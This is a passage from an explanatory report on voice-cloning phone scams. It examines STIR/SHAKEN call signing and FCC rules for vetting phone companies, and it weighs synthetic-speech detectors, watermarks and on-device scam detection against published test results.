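This evidence is weak because commercial tools are easier to identify. After the Biden calls, the audio-security company Pindrop cleaned up a copy of the recording, and ElevenLabs' detector rated it an 84% match with ElevenLabs technology. If someone had made the clone with a private copy of an open-weight model, there would have been no company account to find. In the New York case against three men accused of imitating executives, prosecutors didn't name the software.

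Offenders also chose their tools when many companies only required users to tick a box, so those choices can't show what offenders would do if every company compared voices and checked identities. Some would give up and others would switch to something else, in proportions that probably depend on who the offenders are.

A strict check would probably work best against people acting alone. Brookman mentions a high school athletic director in Maryland who reportedly cloned the principal's voice and used it to fake racist and antisemitic remarks, after the two discussed the director's poor work. Someone with a grudge and no technical skill might give up if the first few websites refused. But an organized scam group needs only one person who can install an open-weight model and set it up for everyone else. That person could also sell the finished tool to other criminals, who would then need no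 skill to avoid the safeguards.

There is stronger evidence that hosted services' records help investigators trace a fraud than that their safeguards prevent one. A service that fails to stop a fraud may still have an account, a payment and the text that the voice spoke. ElevenLabs found the account behind the Biden message within days. But such records lead first to whoever made the audio, who in the New Hampshire case was Paul Carpenter. Investigators still needed the phone companies or Carpenter himself to trace the message to Kramer.

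Better evidence would have to come from offenders' own equipment. Police who seize computers in voice-fraud cases could report whether they found open-weight models or logins to commercial services. Even a few dozen cases would be more informative than today's impressions, although police probably catch more of the careless offenders, who are also more likely to use a traceable service.

Researchers could also track the number of cloned-voice scams after a large company tightens its rules, for example if ElevenLabs required a spoken consent statement for every instant clone. A fall would suggest that the companies' safeguards work, while no change would support the objection that scammers can switch to other tools, provided that other hosted services had introduced similar checks and offenders hadn't moved to a laxer company.

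A quicker study would collect recordings of suspected scam calls and have each voice company run its own detector on all of them. The matches would show roughly how much of the fraud came from hosted services. Detectors would miss some matches because of poor phone audio, and the unmatched fakes could also come from open-weight models or from companies that didn't take part. Scammers' voicemails would be the easiest place to start because they are already recorded.

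## Can phone companies keep scam calls off the network?

A scammer who runs open-weight software on a private laptop can avoid every voice company and agent platform, but still needs a phone company to reach the victim's phone. A 2019 law gave US phone companies until June 2021 to start signing caller ID information, with extra time for some. FCC rules also require them to know their customers and to act against illegal traffic. These requirements have made calls easier to trace, but they haven't kept scammers off the network. In one vendor's monthly count, nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned, and many illegal calls carry the highest grade of signature. The FCC is now putting more effort into deciding which companies may use the network.

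### One call and its signature

Suppose that a clinic in Ohio phones a patient to move an appointment. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the call goes through six steps:

1. The clinic's phone company, the originating provider, receives the call along with the number that the clinic wants to display.
2. The provider chooses a grade. It can give an A if it knows the clinic and the clinic's right to use the number. Only the company that puts a call onto the internet-based phone network may give an A or a B.
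3. The provider writes its own name, the clinic's number and the grade into a small package of data. It signs the package with a private digital key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
4. Any phone companies in between pass the package along.
5. The patient's phone company, the terminating provider, uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the package.
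6. The terminating provider's software uses the grade as one clue in deciding whether to connect, label or block the call.

The public key helps only if the patient's phone company knows whose key it is. A digital certificate identifies the key's owner, and the originating provider must get one from an approved issuer. There were 11 approved issuers in spring 2026. According to the FCC, a company qualifies for a certificate if it has a revenue form on file, a company number and an entry in the FCC's robocall mitigation database. The STI Governance Authority, an industry body, sets these conditions, none of which requires proof that the company is a genuine business or an honest one.

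A verified signature identifies the company that vouched for a number, but it can't show that the company checked properly, that the caller is honest or that the voice is human. The system works against spoofing, which scammers need only when the number itself has to be convincing.

### How signatures get lost

The signed package travels inside an internet message. Some phone companies still connect to each other through older circuits that can't carry it. If the clinic's call crosses one of these links, the signature is lost and doesn't return, even if the call later moves back to the internet. A later company can sign the call again, but it doesn't know the clinic, so the best grade it can honestly give is a C.

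When the FCC asked for views on how well the system works, eight respondents mentioned the older links as a weakness and five mentioned undeserved A grades, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. A dishonest company could benefit from using an older link, which strips the company's name from the call. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to bar companies from deliberately routing calls over these links and from accepting unsigned calls over internet links. ATIS, an industry group that publishes the signing standards, has cautioned the FCC that any rule for signing calls on the older links should not rest mainly on a technical standard without independent legal and factual analysis.

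TransNexus sells signing and robocall-blocking software, and it counts the calls that hundreds of phone companies using its products receive from other companies. Signed calls made up 38.0% of the total in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), the lowest share in 18 months. The share rose to 44.9% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) and 54.8% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), the highest the company has seen. The sample covers only one vendor's customers, so the national share could be higher or lower. In the August figures, calls signed with an A, B or C attestation make up only 47.5% of the total, and TransNexus doesn't explain the 7.3-point gap between that and the share of signed calls.

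TNS (2024), which sells call analysis and network services to carriers, found that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers, including AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, carried signatures in 2023. The two vendors' figures don't conflict, because TransNexus counts calls from companies of every size. In its 2026 report, TNS still described a gap between the largest carriers and smaller ones, which it said "face a fundamentally different financial calculus". Both vendors sell products meant to close the gap, so they have a commercial reason to draw attention to it.

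### What a grade is worth

TransNexus also estimates how many calls with each grade are robocalls. The figures below are for August 2026.

| Grade | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls with that grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A call with a C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. But most signed calls get an A, so A calls still account for many of the robocalls. Multiplying the two columns suggests that about 39% of the graded robocalls had an A, 16% a B and 45% a C. A phone company that blocked every C call would have stopped fewer than half of these robocalls, and 92 of every 100 calls it blocked would not have been robocalls. Some of the other eight would have been lawful reminders or political messages, because TransNexus includes lawful robocalls in its count.

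The company also ranks phone companies by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls. In August, the ten with the highest shares gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, down from 89.4% for the top ten in September 2025 and 87.7% in January. The fall could mean that these companies now grade more honestly, or just that different companies made the list.

More worryingly, the FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed numbers belonging to 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A or B grade. Any A was wrong, because the caller had no right to use the number, but a B could be accurate because it means only that the provider knows its customer. The figure combines the two grades, so it doesn't show how many were wrong.

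Figures from TNS, also in the FCC's record, avoid this problem. In the first half of 2025 TNS looked at calls displaying invalid numbers, for which no proper check could justify an A. Some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8% of these calls, compared with 57% among other carriers. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have an A. The TransNexus figure was 39%, but it covered all robocalls, including legal ones.

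### Have robocalls become rarer?

The law requires the FCC to review the system every three years. In the first review, in 2022, the FCC found the system effective as designed, provided that phone companies applied it properly, according to a later FCC order (2024). Many companies did not apply it properly. In the second review, in 2025, the FCC acknowledged that some calls receive undeserved grades and described how those grades can mislead the software that blocks and labels calls. Commissioner Olivia Trusty (2026) wrote that companies had followed the rules inconsistently over about five years, with uneven results.

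Robocalls remain common. The call-blocking company YouMail counted almost 4.9 billion in October 2024, 6.5% more than a year earlier, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Takes Aim at Third Parties in the STIR/SHAKEN Caller ID Framework*. Its total for 2025 was above 50 billion. These counts include lawful calls, so illegal calls could have fallen while calls from pharmacies and airlines rose.

Complaint data suggest the opposite. The FCC received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. People may have received fewer illegal calls, or they may have stopped answering unknown numbers and lost interest in complaining. Neither measure shows how many illegal calls there would have been without signatures.

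There is better evidence that scammers adapted. The FCC (2025) said in December 2025 that scammers had got around call signing and traceback by exploiting the growing number of internet phone companies with access to phone numbers. A scammer who used to display a stranger's number can rent one instead, and the signature on the call will then be accurate. This is still some progress, because renting a number creates an account and a payment that investigators can look for, and scammers can no longer display a bank's own number as easily. But the change hinders a recording more than it hinders a voice agent that can explain why the bank is calling from an unfamiliar number.

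### The knowledge gap

Some wrong grades are honest mistakes, because the company that signs a call often lacks the facts it needs to grade it. The FCC calls this a "knowledge gap".

This can happen when a business gets its phone numbers from one company and places its calls through another. The Ohio clinic might have gotten its number from its local phone company 20 years ago but now call patients through a cheaper internet calling service. The calling service signs the calls, but only the local company has records showing that the number belongs to the clinic, so the calling service should normally give these calls a B.

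The gap can also open when companies resell phone service. An originating provider may sell service in bulk to a reseller, which sells it to a smaller reseller that serves the clinic. The originating provider knows the first reseller but may never have heard of the clinic. Both problems can affect the same call.

The provider can take the customer's word for what it doesn't know, as Lingo did before the New Hampshire calls. It also has a reason to give high grades, because honest callers with low grades may have their calls blocked or labeled as spam. Convo, which provides a video relay service that lets Deaf people make phone calls, told the FCC that this could happen to its users' calls if they received a C.

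In May 2026 the FCC proposed limiting what counts as proof that a caller may use a number. The originating provider could give a call an A grade if it had assigned the number to the customer itself. Otherwise, a reseller could show a "delegate certificate", a digital document from the company that supplied the number, confirming the reseller's authority over it. The provider's software could verify the certificate, so the provider would not have to rely on an unsupported promise. In 2024 the FCC had declined to make companies accept these certificates because it lacked evidence about the costs and benefits, and it is now asking how widely they are used. The FCC also wants the company that deals directly with the caller to choose the grade, even if it is a small reseller.

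It is unclear how much of the bad grading these changes would fix, because the FCC's proposal gives two explanations for it. The FCC first says that the "primary cause" is a lack of detail about what the standards allow, then says in the next paragraph that the "main driver" is dishonest phone companies. More detailed rules would help companies that misunderstand the standards, but they may not stop companies that knowingly give false grades.

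The evidence suggests that both are right, but about different things. TNS's 57% is an average for carriers outside the top tier, and it seems too high for a few dishonest companies to explain. Illegal calls, however, come mostly from a small group. ZipDX, a phone company that analyzes robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in its data and 45 accounted for 90%. Those 45 are fewer than one in 200 of the 10,872 phone companies in the FCC's database in April 2026. Clearer grading rules could therefore correct many signatures while stopping few scam calls. Removing several dozen companies might stop many scam calls, at least until new companies replaced them, but correct few signatures.

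### A list of companies allowed to connect

The FCC removes companies mainly through its robocall mitigation database, which opened in April 2021. At first only companies that originate or deliver calls had to file, but now every company that handles a call must. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a filing includes details of the business, whether it signs its calls, and its plan for preventing illegal ones. Anyone can read the filings online. Phone companies may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't in the database, so removal can put a company out of business.

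In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database, according to Cord Cutters News' *The FCC Will Discuss Further Crackdowns on Robocallers in December*. That equals about a tenth of the roughly 11,000 filings in the database in July 2026. The number is a poor measure of fraud because the FCC removed these companies for not complying with its rules, and a small firm that neglected its paperwork would count the same as one that carried scam calls every day.

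A more targeted case followed in October 2026, when the FCC ordered US phone companies to block all traffic from Digital Solutions Inc., which had not dealt with suspected illegal robocalls or corrected problems in its database filing, according to Keith (2026) in *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*.

The people behind a removed company can start another one. The Industry Traceback Group has told the FCC that some groups of phone companies appear to be a single operation under several names. The FCC is also looking into whether people file entries for dummy companies in advance so that they can start sending illegal calls at short notice. If so, removing a company might interrupt a scam operation only until it switches to another name.

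The STI Governance Authority can separately exclude a company by withdrawing its permission to get the certificates it needs to sign calls. By May 2026, the authority had permanently done this on its own initiative only to companies that failed to pay their fees or report their revenue. It told the FCC that it had contacted some companies about wrong grades and that they had fixed the problems. As far as the FCC knew, the authority had not suspended or removed any of the firms that issue certificates.

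The authority defends its record in the *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), which says the system was left to the industry partly because the industry could react quickly. The report says it did so in 2025, when many companies left or joined the list of authorized signers after FCC orders. But those changes were responses to the government, and the FCC complains that the authority rarely acts first, even when reports of bad grading are well known. The FCC has proposed that the authority regularly get information from the Industry Traceback Group and from firms that analyze calls, and report to the FCC every quarter on what it has done.

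Withdrawing a company's certificate may not stop it from signing calls. The traceback group found a small number of companies that kept doing so after losing their certificates.

### What traceback adds

A signature can shorten a traceback because it identifies the company that signed the call. A false A grade misleads the terminating provider during the call, but the signature still shows afterwards who vouched for the caller. Call signing may therefore have been more useful for finding people to hold responsible than for warning the person who picks up.

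Finding the source of scam calls doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The National Consumer Law Center gave the FCC the example of SK Teleco. The companies carrying its calls had learned from numerous tracebacks that it was a source of scam robocalls, but they kept carrying its calls. They had a motive, since phone companies earn more when they carry more calls. Numeracle made this point about originating carriers, which it said earn money on the volume of traffic rather than its integrity.

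Traceback also depends on somebody noticing the call. When a recorded message reaches thousands of people, someone will soon report it. A voice agent that has a different conversation with each victim leaves no identical recordings to compare. A family that pays a "kidnapper" may also call the police without thinking to ask a phone company to preserve its records. A traceback could still succeed, but investigators would quickly need the time of the call and the number the victim answered.

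### The rules the FCC has adopted and those it has proposed

Some narrower rules are already final. Since September 18, 2025, an FCC rule has required a phone company that hires another firm to sign its calls to choose the grades itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate, so the company's name stays attached to them. In December 2025, the FCC extended its certification requirements on robocalls, public safety and national security to more of the internet phone companies that get numbers directly. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on November 19, 2026, to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers.

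Three larger plans came out between April and July 2026. In July the FCC still described the first two as proposals. *FCC to Vote on Orders Narrowing NEPA, Opening Satellite Spectrum* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the agency had another robocall item on its agenda in September. There is still no clear sign that any of the three plans has become a binding rule.

The April plan, the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), deals with phone providers' customers. It borrows from federal banking rules, which require a bank to collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account and to verify them within a reasonable time afterwards. The FCC wants basic identity details from every customer, and it asks whether high-volume callers should also have to state what their calls are for and which internet address they will call from. The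 provider would check company records, proof of address and signs of a real business, such as a website or shop.

The plan lists several red flags:

- a virtual office or a registered agent in place of a physical address
- a website or email address that is only a few weeks old
- payment in cryptocurrency
- a company that isn't registered in the state where it says it is.

A change in calling patterns, such as a dormant account suddenly making many calls, could trigger a new check. Providers would keep the records for four years after a customer leaves, to match the time limit for penalties in spoofing cases.

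The FCC proposed a starting penalty of $2,500 for every illegal call that results from a provider's failure to know its customer. Lingo put 3,978 fake Biden calls onto the network and settled for $1 million. At $2,500 a call, the penalty would have been more than $9.9 million. Because the proposed penalty applies to each call rather than each customer, it would grow with the harm. A provider would therefore risk the largest penalties from its largest customers, which it also has the most reason to keep.

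The information the FCC listed doesn't include whether an AI system will speak on the calls. That question would be easy to add. Hundreds of long conversations at once would be odd for a dental practice but normal for a company that has declared that it runs voice agents. A scammer could lie, but the lie would be a reason to close the account.

The May plan covers the upstream companies that phone companies accept calls from. The current rule requires phone companies to take "reasonable and effective steps" against any upstream company that sends a high volume of illegal traffic. The FCC would remove the volume condition, so the duty would cover every illegal call. This matters for synthetic voices because a group that clones executives' voices may place only a few calls a day.

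Before connecting a new upstream company, a phone company would have to collect that company's bank details, former business names, copies of its leaders' identity documents and the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of it. It would compare these with other customers' details to spot a banned operator returning under a new name. It would then have to monitor the upstream company's traffic, and refuse or cut off service if the evidence gave it good reason to expect illegal calls.

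The July plan would make it harder for companies to enter the database, easier for the FCC to remove them and harder for them to return once removed. It also raises the possibility of audits. Attorneys general have offered suggestions too, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

The May rules would take effect at least 12 months after official publication, and companies would then have six more months to check the upstream companies they already deal with. If the FCC had adopted the rules in December 2026, the last of those checks would have been due around the middle of 2028.

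### Objections from the industry

Trade groups mostly accept that phone companies should know their customers, but they disagree with the FCC about how closely it should prescribe the checks. The Voice on the Net Coalition and INCOMPAS, which both represent phone and internet companies, suggested that the FCC publish guidance instead of detailed rules and protect any company that follows it from penalties. Industry groups also argue that phone companies need the freedom to respond as scammers change their methods.

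However, the FCC's existing rule already lets each provider decide how to vet its customers, and the FCC says that some do too little. Protecting providers from penalties would also be risky, because a provider might collect the right documents and then ignore a customer who is obviously running a scam. The FCC is asking whether such protection could still leave providers enough reason to look closely at their customers.

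Small firms worry about cost. A company with 500 customers has to write the same procedures as one with 500,000 and also train staff, but has far fewer customers to spread the cost across. WISPA, a trade group for small internet providers, raised the issue with the FCC before the April vote. One possible answer is to demand more only of high-volume callers, which many small providers don't have. Another is to give small companies longer to comply. The FCC has asked about both.

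The cost of checks is easier to defend when they apply to upstream companies. The United States had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024 but has only about 11,000 phone companies, and each of these probably accepts calls directly from a small number of others. Carefully checking those few companies could block the traffic of thousands of callers. The FCC estimates that phone scams cost victims $850 million a year, and the FTC's total for reported losses to scams that began with a call was $1.1 billion in 2025. Better checks would prevent only part of these losses.

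The Cloud Communications Alliance, another trade group, proposed letting providers rely on checks that someone else had already done, which would save time for businesses that use several phone companies. The FCC refused for now, because one careless check could then give a scammer access to every provider that relied on it. Voice-cloning companies face a similar problem when a clone that passed one company's weak consent check is moved to another company's system.

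Privacy is harder to deal with, because thieves also want the records that help investigators. The FCC's plans would leave copies of passports and driving licences with thousands of companies, including some the agency suspects of working with criminals. It has asked what safeguards would be enough but has not settled on any. Stricter identity checks could also make it harder for people without documents or a fixed address to get a phone. The FCC recognizes that risk in its questions about prepaid service, which it says provides affordable access for millions of Americans.

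Some companies could also misuse the rules against competitors by calling a rival suspicious and refusing its calls. The FCC proposes that a refusal must be "objectively reasonable", and that a company must explain its decision in writing five business days before it cuts off service. These requirements would protect honest companies from unfair decisions, but the notice would also warn dishonest ones, which the FCC says can send large numbers of calls in a short time.

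The American Bankers Association supports both the customer checks and the upstream checks. Its member banks see their own customers empty accounts because a fake bank employee told them to, but the banks wouldn't have to pay for the phone companies' new procedures.

### Vetting when the caller can be a machine

One of the FCC's proposed checks on an upstream company is a spoken conversation with an owner or senior manager. This used to be a reasonable way to find out whether a person existed, but it is weaker now that a voice agent can answer the phone and talk about the business. The FCC has noticed a related problem and lists staff photos that look AI-generated as a warning sign on a company's website. Bank records and a visit to the office would be stronger evidence than a phone call.

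The other assumption is that scam campaigns can be recognized by their call patterns. The FCC asks whether companies should monitor measures that an industry code of conduct recommends, including the average length of calls, the share that are very short and the share that people answer. These measures work against recorded messages because most people hang up on a recording within seconds. A voice agent that keeps people talking would raise the average length and reduce the share of very short calls, so its operation could look more like a normal business than a recorded campaign does.

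Small operations would be the hardest to catch. The extra checks in the April plan apply to customers who make large numbers of calls, and the FCC hasn't decided what counts as large. It is still asking what identification mobile companies collect from prepaid SIM buyers, and how often scammers use these cards. Someone who used a prepaid phone and a cloned voice to call a dozen grandparents a day would have a genuine number and a correct A-level attestation, and would make no more calls than many honest customers.

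## Can a fake voice or a scam be detected during the call?

A phone company will see little unusual about a scammer who calls a dozen grandparents a day from a genuine number, but software can check the call itself for evidence in three ways. A synthetic-speech detector checks the sound for signs that a computer generated it. A watermark reader looks for a hidden mark that the voice's maker added to the sound. A scam detector monitors the conversation for suspicious requests, such as payment in gift cards.

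Checks for a synthetic voice, a watermark and a scam can give different results for the same call. A pharmacy's voice agent calling about a prescription uses a synthetic voice, which may carry a watermark, but the call is not a scam. A human fraudster posing as a bank is running a scam without a synthetic voice.

### How software recognizes a synthetic voice

Listeners are unreliable judges of scam callers' voices, as Bhatti and colleagues found, but software can use patterns too fine for people to hear. The Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a standard design with three parts:

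1. A neural network that has already learned from a large amount of speech turns the recording into a series of numerical descriptions, each covering a brief moment.
2. A second stage combines these into one description of the whole clip, giving more weight to the most informative moments.
3. A classifier turns that description into a probability that the speech is fake.

The developers trained the detector on real speech and on fakes from many generators. In each round they used 1,000 examples from every generator, so that the most common generators didn't dominate. They also degraded about half the clips by adding noise and echo, cutting out high frequencies, running the sound through phone codecs (programs that compress speech for transmission) and deleting 20-millisecond pieces, as a bad internet connection does. Otherwise the detector might have learned to rely on traces that exist only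 in clean recordings.

A detector gives each voice a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real people. Researchers often compare detectors by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. At an equal error rate of 5%, a detector misses five of every 100 fakes and flags five of every 100 real voices.

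Teffic-Audio's equal error rate was 1.454% across 14 public test sets. The sets come from an academic leaderboard, *Speech DF Arena* (2025), which found that detectors often did well on some sets but struggled with unfamiliar ones. Teffic-Audio had an advantage because its training data included the official training portions of several of the sets. The equal error rate is also a generous measure, because testers use the answers to find the threshold where the rates of false alarms and missed fakes are equal. A phone company has to choose its threshold before it knows which voices are fake.

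### Better scores on newer fakes

Detectors available in 2024 coped badly with unfamiliar material in ASVspoof 5, the fifth round of a research competition. The test set had 680,774 recordings and included 16 attack methods that didn't appear in the training data. The organizers supplied some of the best detectors of recent years as a baseline, and *ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes their performance as "relatively poor". One of them had an equal error rate of 29.12%, meaning that it misclassified about 29% of the fake voices and the same share of the real ones. The best team among those allowed to use outside training data reached 2.59%.

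The other test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, much of it from social media. It measured how often a detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. AASIST, a widely used open-source detector, scored 43%, down from almost 100% on its original test. Two other detectors scored 53% and 58%.

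The best commercial detector in that study labeled 89% of the audio correctly. Even that figure may be too high, because the study's own labels partly depended on commercial detectors. When the researchers couldn't trace a clip's origin, they labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors called it fake.

Scores have since risen quickly. The firm Podonos tests detectors on 4,524 English clips, half real and half generated by about 25 voice systems, including ElevenLabs, and keeps the answers private. In the first release, in May 2026, the best detector was right 98.05% of the time, and two of eight detectors reached 95%. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports that by October 29 the top score was 99.93% and 13 of 28 detectors had reached 95%. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh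 work for Neural Defend, whose two detectors tied for first with three errors each, but Podonos did the scoring.

Most open-source detectors have fallen behind, largely because their training data is old. Nine of the 11 that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, and one labeled every clip as fake. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in performance on 28 hours of social media audio featuring 180 public figures in 14 languages. Training one open-source detector on a newer collection of fakes cut its equal error rate on that audio from 49% to 28%.

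The 99.93% probably overstates how well a detector would do outside this test. All the real speech comes from three public collections, which may have been in the detectors' training data. Vendors also see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so they can withhold bad scores. The clips are also studio quality. Podonos has made phone-quality versions of all 4,524 but hasn't published results for them. It also warns that the test covers only English and will need new fakes as new voice models appear.

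### Effects of a phone line on the evidence

A traditional phone line carries only sound between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so any traces of synthesis outside that range disappear. The codec then discards more detail to save data. If a fraudster plays the voice through a loudspeaker into a phone, the room adds echo.

The most realistic test comes from Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025). Eighty people around the world phoned call-center agents, playing both honest customers and fraudsters. The callers improvised around a script and used ten speech generators. When set to flag 1% of real voices as fake, the detector caught 88.2% of the fakes that callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those they played through a loudspeaker. These figures are averages of decisions made after two to 15 seconds of speech, so the detector could have raised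 an alarm early in a call.

A voice agent sends its audio into the call digitally, so the 88.2% figure better indicates how often this detector would catch one. But the test included just 1,143 segments of real speech, so the 1% false-alarm setting is based on only about 11 false alarms.

Training data mattered more than the detector's size. A small model trained partly on fake voices that the team had sent through real phone calls beat models about 90 times larger that were trained only on standard datasets.

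Newer detectors may have closed much of the gap. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), Neural Defend reports an equal error rate of 0.14% on the whole ASVspoof 5 test. The rate stayed between 0.10% and 0.29% on recordings that had gone through low-bandwidth call codecs or real devices, so compression alone no longer seems to be a serious obstacle. But the fakes in this test date from 2024 or earlier and are based on audiobook readings rather than conversations. Microsoft's test included conversations and a variety of phones, but its recordings are private, so 2026 detectors can't be tested on them unless Microsoft shares them.

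Calls over messaging apps distort speech in other ways. The apps suppress background noise, cancel echo and fill in missing sound. *RTCFake* (2026) offers researchers about 600 hours of speech sent through such services. According to *AUDDT* (2025), a sensitive detector may mistake the effects of noise suppression on a real voice for signs of a fake. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, similarly found that heavy compression by two AI-based codecs mainly made detectors worse at recognizing real voices.

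Speed is less of a problem than it was. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that many detectors still expect a complete recording, and *SENTRY* (2026) notes that the money is gone by the time anyone analyzes a recording. But Neural Defend's smaller model judges a clip of about five seconds in 89 milliseconds, by the company's own measurement, which is fast enough to check a call every few seconds.

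### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose a phone company checks a million calls, of which 1,000 are scams that use a synthetic voice. A detector that catches 95% of these scams raises 950 correct alarms. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,000 calls, it raises 9,990 false alarms. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms are then correct.

The 1% is the detector's false-positive rate, the share of harmless calls it wrongly flags. Because harmless calls far outnumber scams, this rate matters more than the share of scams caught. The table repeats the calculation with error rates from the tests above.

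| Detector | Scams caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Microsoft's, on fakes fed directly into real calls | 882 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Pindrop's, on studio clips | 963 | 61,938 | 2% |
| Neural Defend's, on studio clips | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |

Even the top performer in the Podonos test would be wrong about as often as it was right, and others would be far worse. At its normal setting, Reality Defender's product flagged as fake 53.7% of the real voices for which it gave a verdict.

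The 1,000 scams are an assumption, because nobody knows the true number. A detector's alarms are right much more often where scams are more common. If a bank used the same 95% detector only on calls about unusual transfers, and one in 20 of those calls was a synthetic scam, about 83% of the alarms would be right. This favors checking a few risky calls over screening every call.

Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would not separate scams from legitimate calls. Suppose that another 20,000 of the million calls come from legitimate voice agents that confirm appointments or take orders. The detector would correctly flag 21,000 synthetic voices, of which only 1,000 would be scams. It would also flag every call made by someone who speaks with a clone of their own voice because of an illness.

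A warning limited to "this voice is synthetic" is most useful when the caller claims to be a particular person, such as the listener's daughter.

### Watermarks in synthetic speech

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the voice's maker adds the evidence deliberately. One program makes changes to the sound that are too small for people to hear, and a matching program detects them. Developers usually train the two together and distort the audio in between, so that the mark can survive ordinary processing. Human speech shouldn't contain the mark by chance, so a clear match is strong evidence that the voice is synthetic. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) notes that laws increasingly require such marking, most prominently the European Union's AI Act.

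Independent tests in 2025 found that the watermarks were fragile. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) reports that none of the watermarks it tested survived every type of processing. AI-based codecs that compress speech heavily were especially damaging, and a media platform that adopted one could erase watermarks unintentionally. *SoK* (2025), which tested seven watermarking methods, found that voice conversion also made watermarks much less reliable.

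Newer watermark designs are more robust. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) combines tougher training with an error-correcting code, which lets the detector recover a message when some of it is missing. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* reports promising results on AI codecs that were not used in its system's training. Both results come from the designs' own developers.

Even a more robust watermark works only if the speech model's maker adds it. Many speech models are open-weight, and a scammer can choose one that doesn't watermark its output, so the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a voice is human. The victim's phone would also need software to detect each voice company's watermark, unless the companies agreed on a common one.

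Watermarks may be more useful for identifying honest AI calls. If reputable voice companies marked everything they produced, a phone could display "AI voice" when a clinic's agent called, without guessing from the sound. Watermarks could also help investigators work out which company's software a scammer used. Without them, investigators have to infer the source from traces in the sound. *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes* (Klein, Tak and colleagues, 2026) examines how phone bandwidth and codecs make that harder.

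### The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge

In April 2024 the FTC announced the winners of a contest for ways to protect people from voice cloning. Three winners split $35,000, and a fourth entrant, Pindrop, received a recognition award, MeriTalk reported.

AI Detect, from a small company, OmniSpeech, was a synthetic-speech detector for apps and devices. DeFake, by Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, instead protects a recording before anyone copies it, by adding distortions that people can't hear but that make the voice harder to clone. This could help a politician or podcaster who treats every recording before posting it. It can't protect clips that are already online, and a scammer may not need any others.

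OriginStory, by Visar Berisha and three colleagues, certifies human speech instead of detecting fakes. Sensors already in most devices would measure a speaker's voice and body signals together to confirm, at the moment of recording, that a person is talking, though that person could still be a scammer. It wouldn't matter how good the fakes became, but the caller's device would need the system, so an uncertified call would be suspicious only once most phones had it.

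Pindrop's later record is the easiest to follow. Khoury (2024), in *Pindrop Named a Winner in FTC Voice Cloning Challenge*, called the company the only winner among large organizations. On the Podonos test in October 2026, its detector was right 95.05% of the time and ranked 13th of 28. OmniSpeech isn't in that ranking. It is unclear whether many people use DeFake or OriginStory, and neither seems to have become standard in ordinary phone calls. The prize money was small for turning a prototype into something phone makers would install.

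### Listening for the scam itself

A scam detector can work without identifying who or what is speaking. Google's Scam Detection runs on the phone and analyzes the conversation as it happens, so its alert would be the same for a human caller and a voice agent. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who wants gift cards to complete a delivery. The phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning that the call may be a scam.

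The feature now covers calls on Google's Pixel phones in 12 countries, and Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* says it is being extended to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. It is off by default. On the Galaxy S26, it is also off for calls with anyone in the owner's contacts, according to 9to5Google's *Scam Detection comes to Samsung’s S26 Phone app*. This protects family conversations and avoids many false alarms, but it also appears to leave a gap for a caller who clones a grandson's voice and spoofs his saved number.

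South Korea has faced more pressure and gone further. Its police recorded 854.5 billion won in losses to voice phishing in 2024, and three-quarters of that amount in the first half of 2025 alone, according to *LG Uplus*, a case study by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Samsung introduced its own warnings there on two folding phones in 2025. The software has separate alerts for suspected and confirmed scams, according to *Samsung details how Galaxy phones protect people from voice phishing* (Shaik, 2025).

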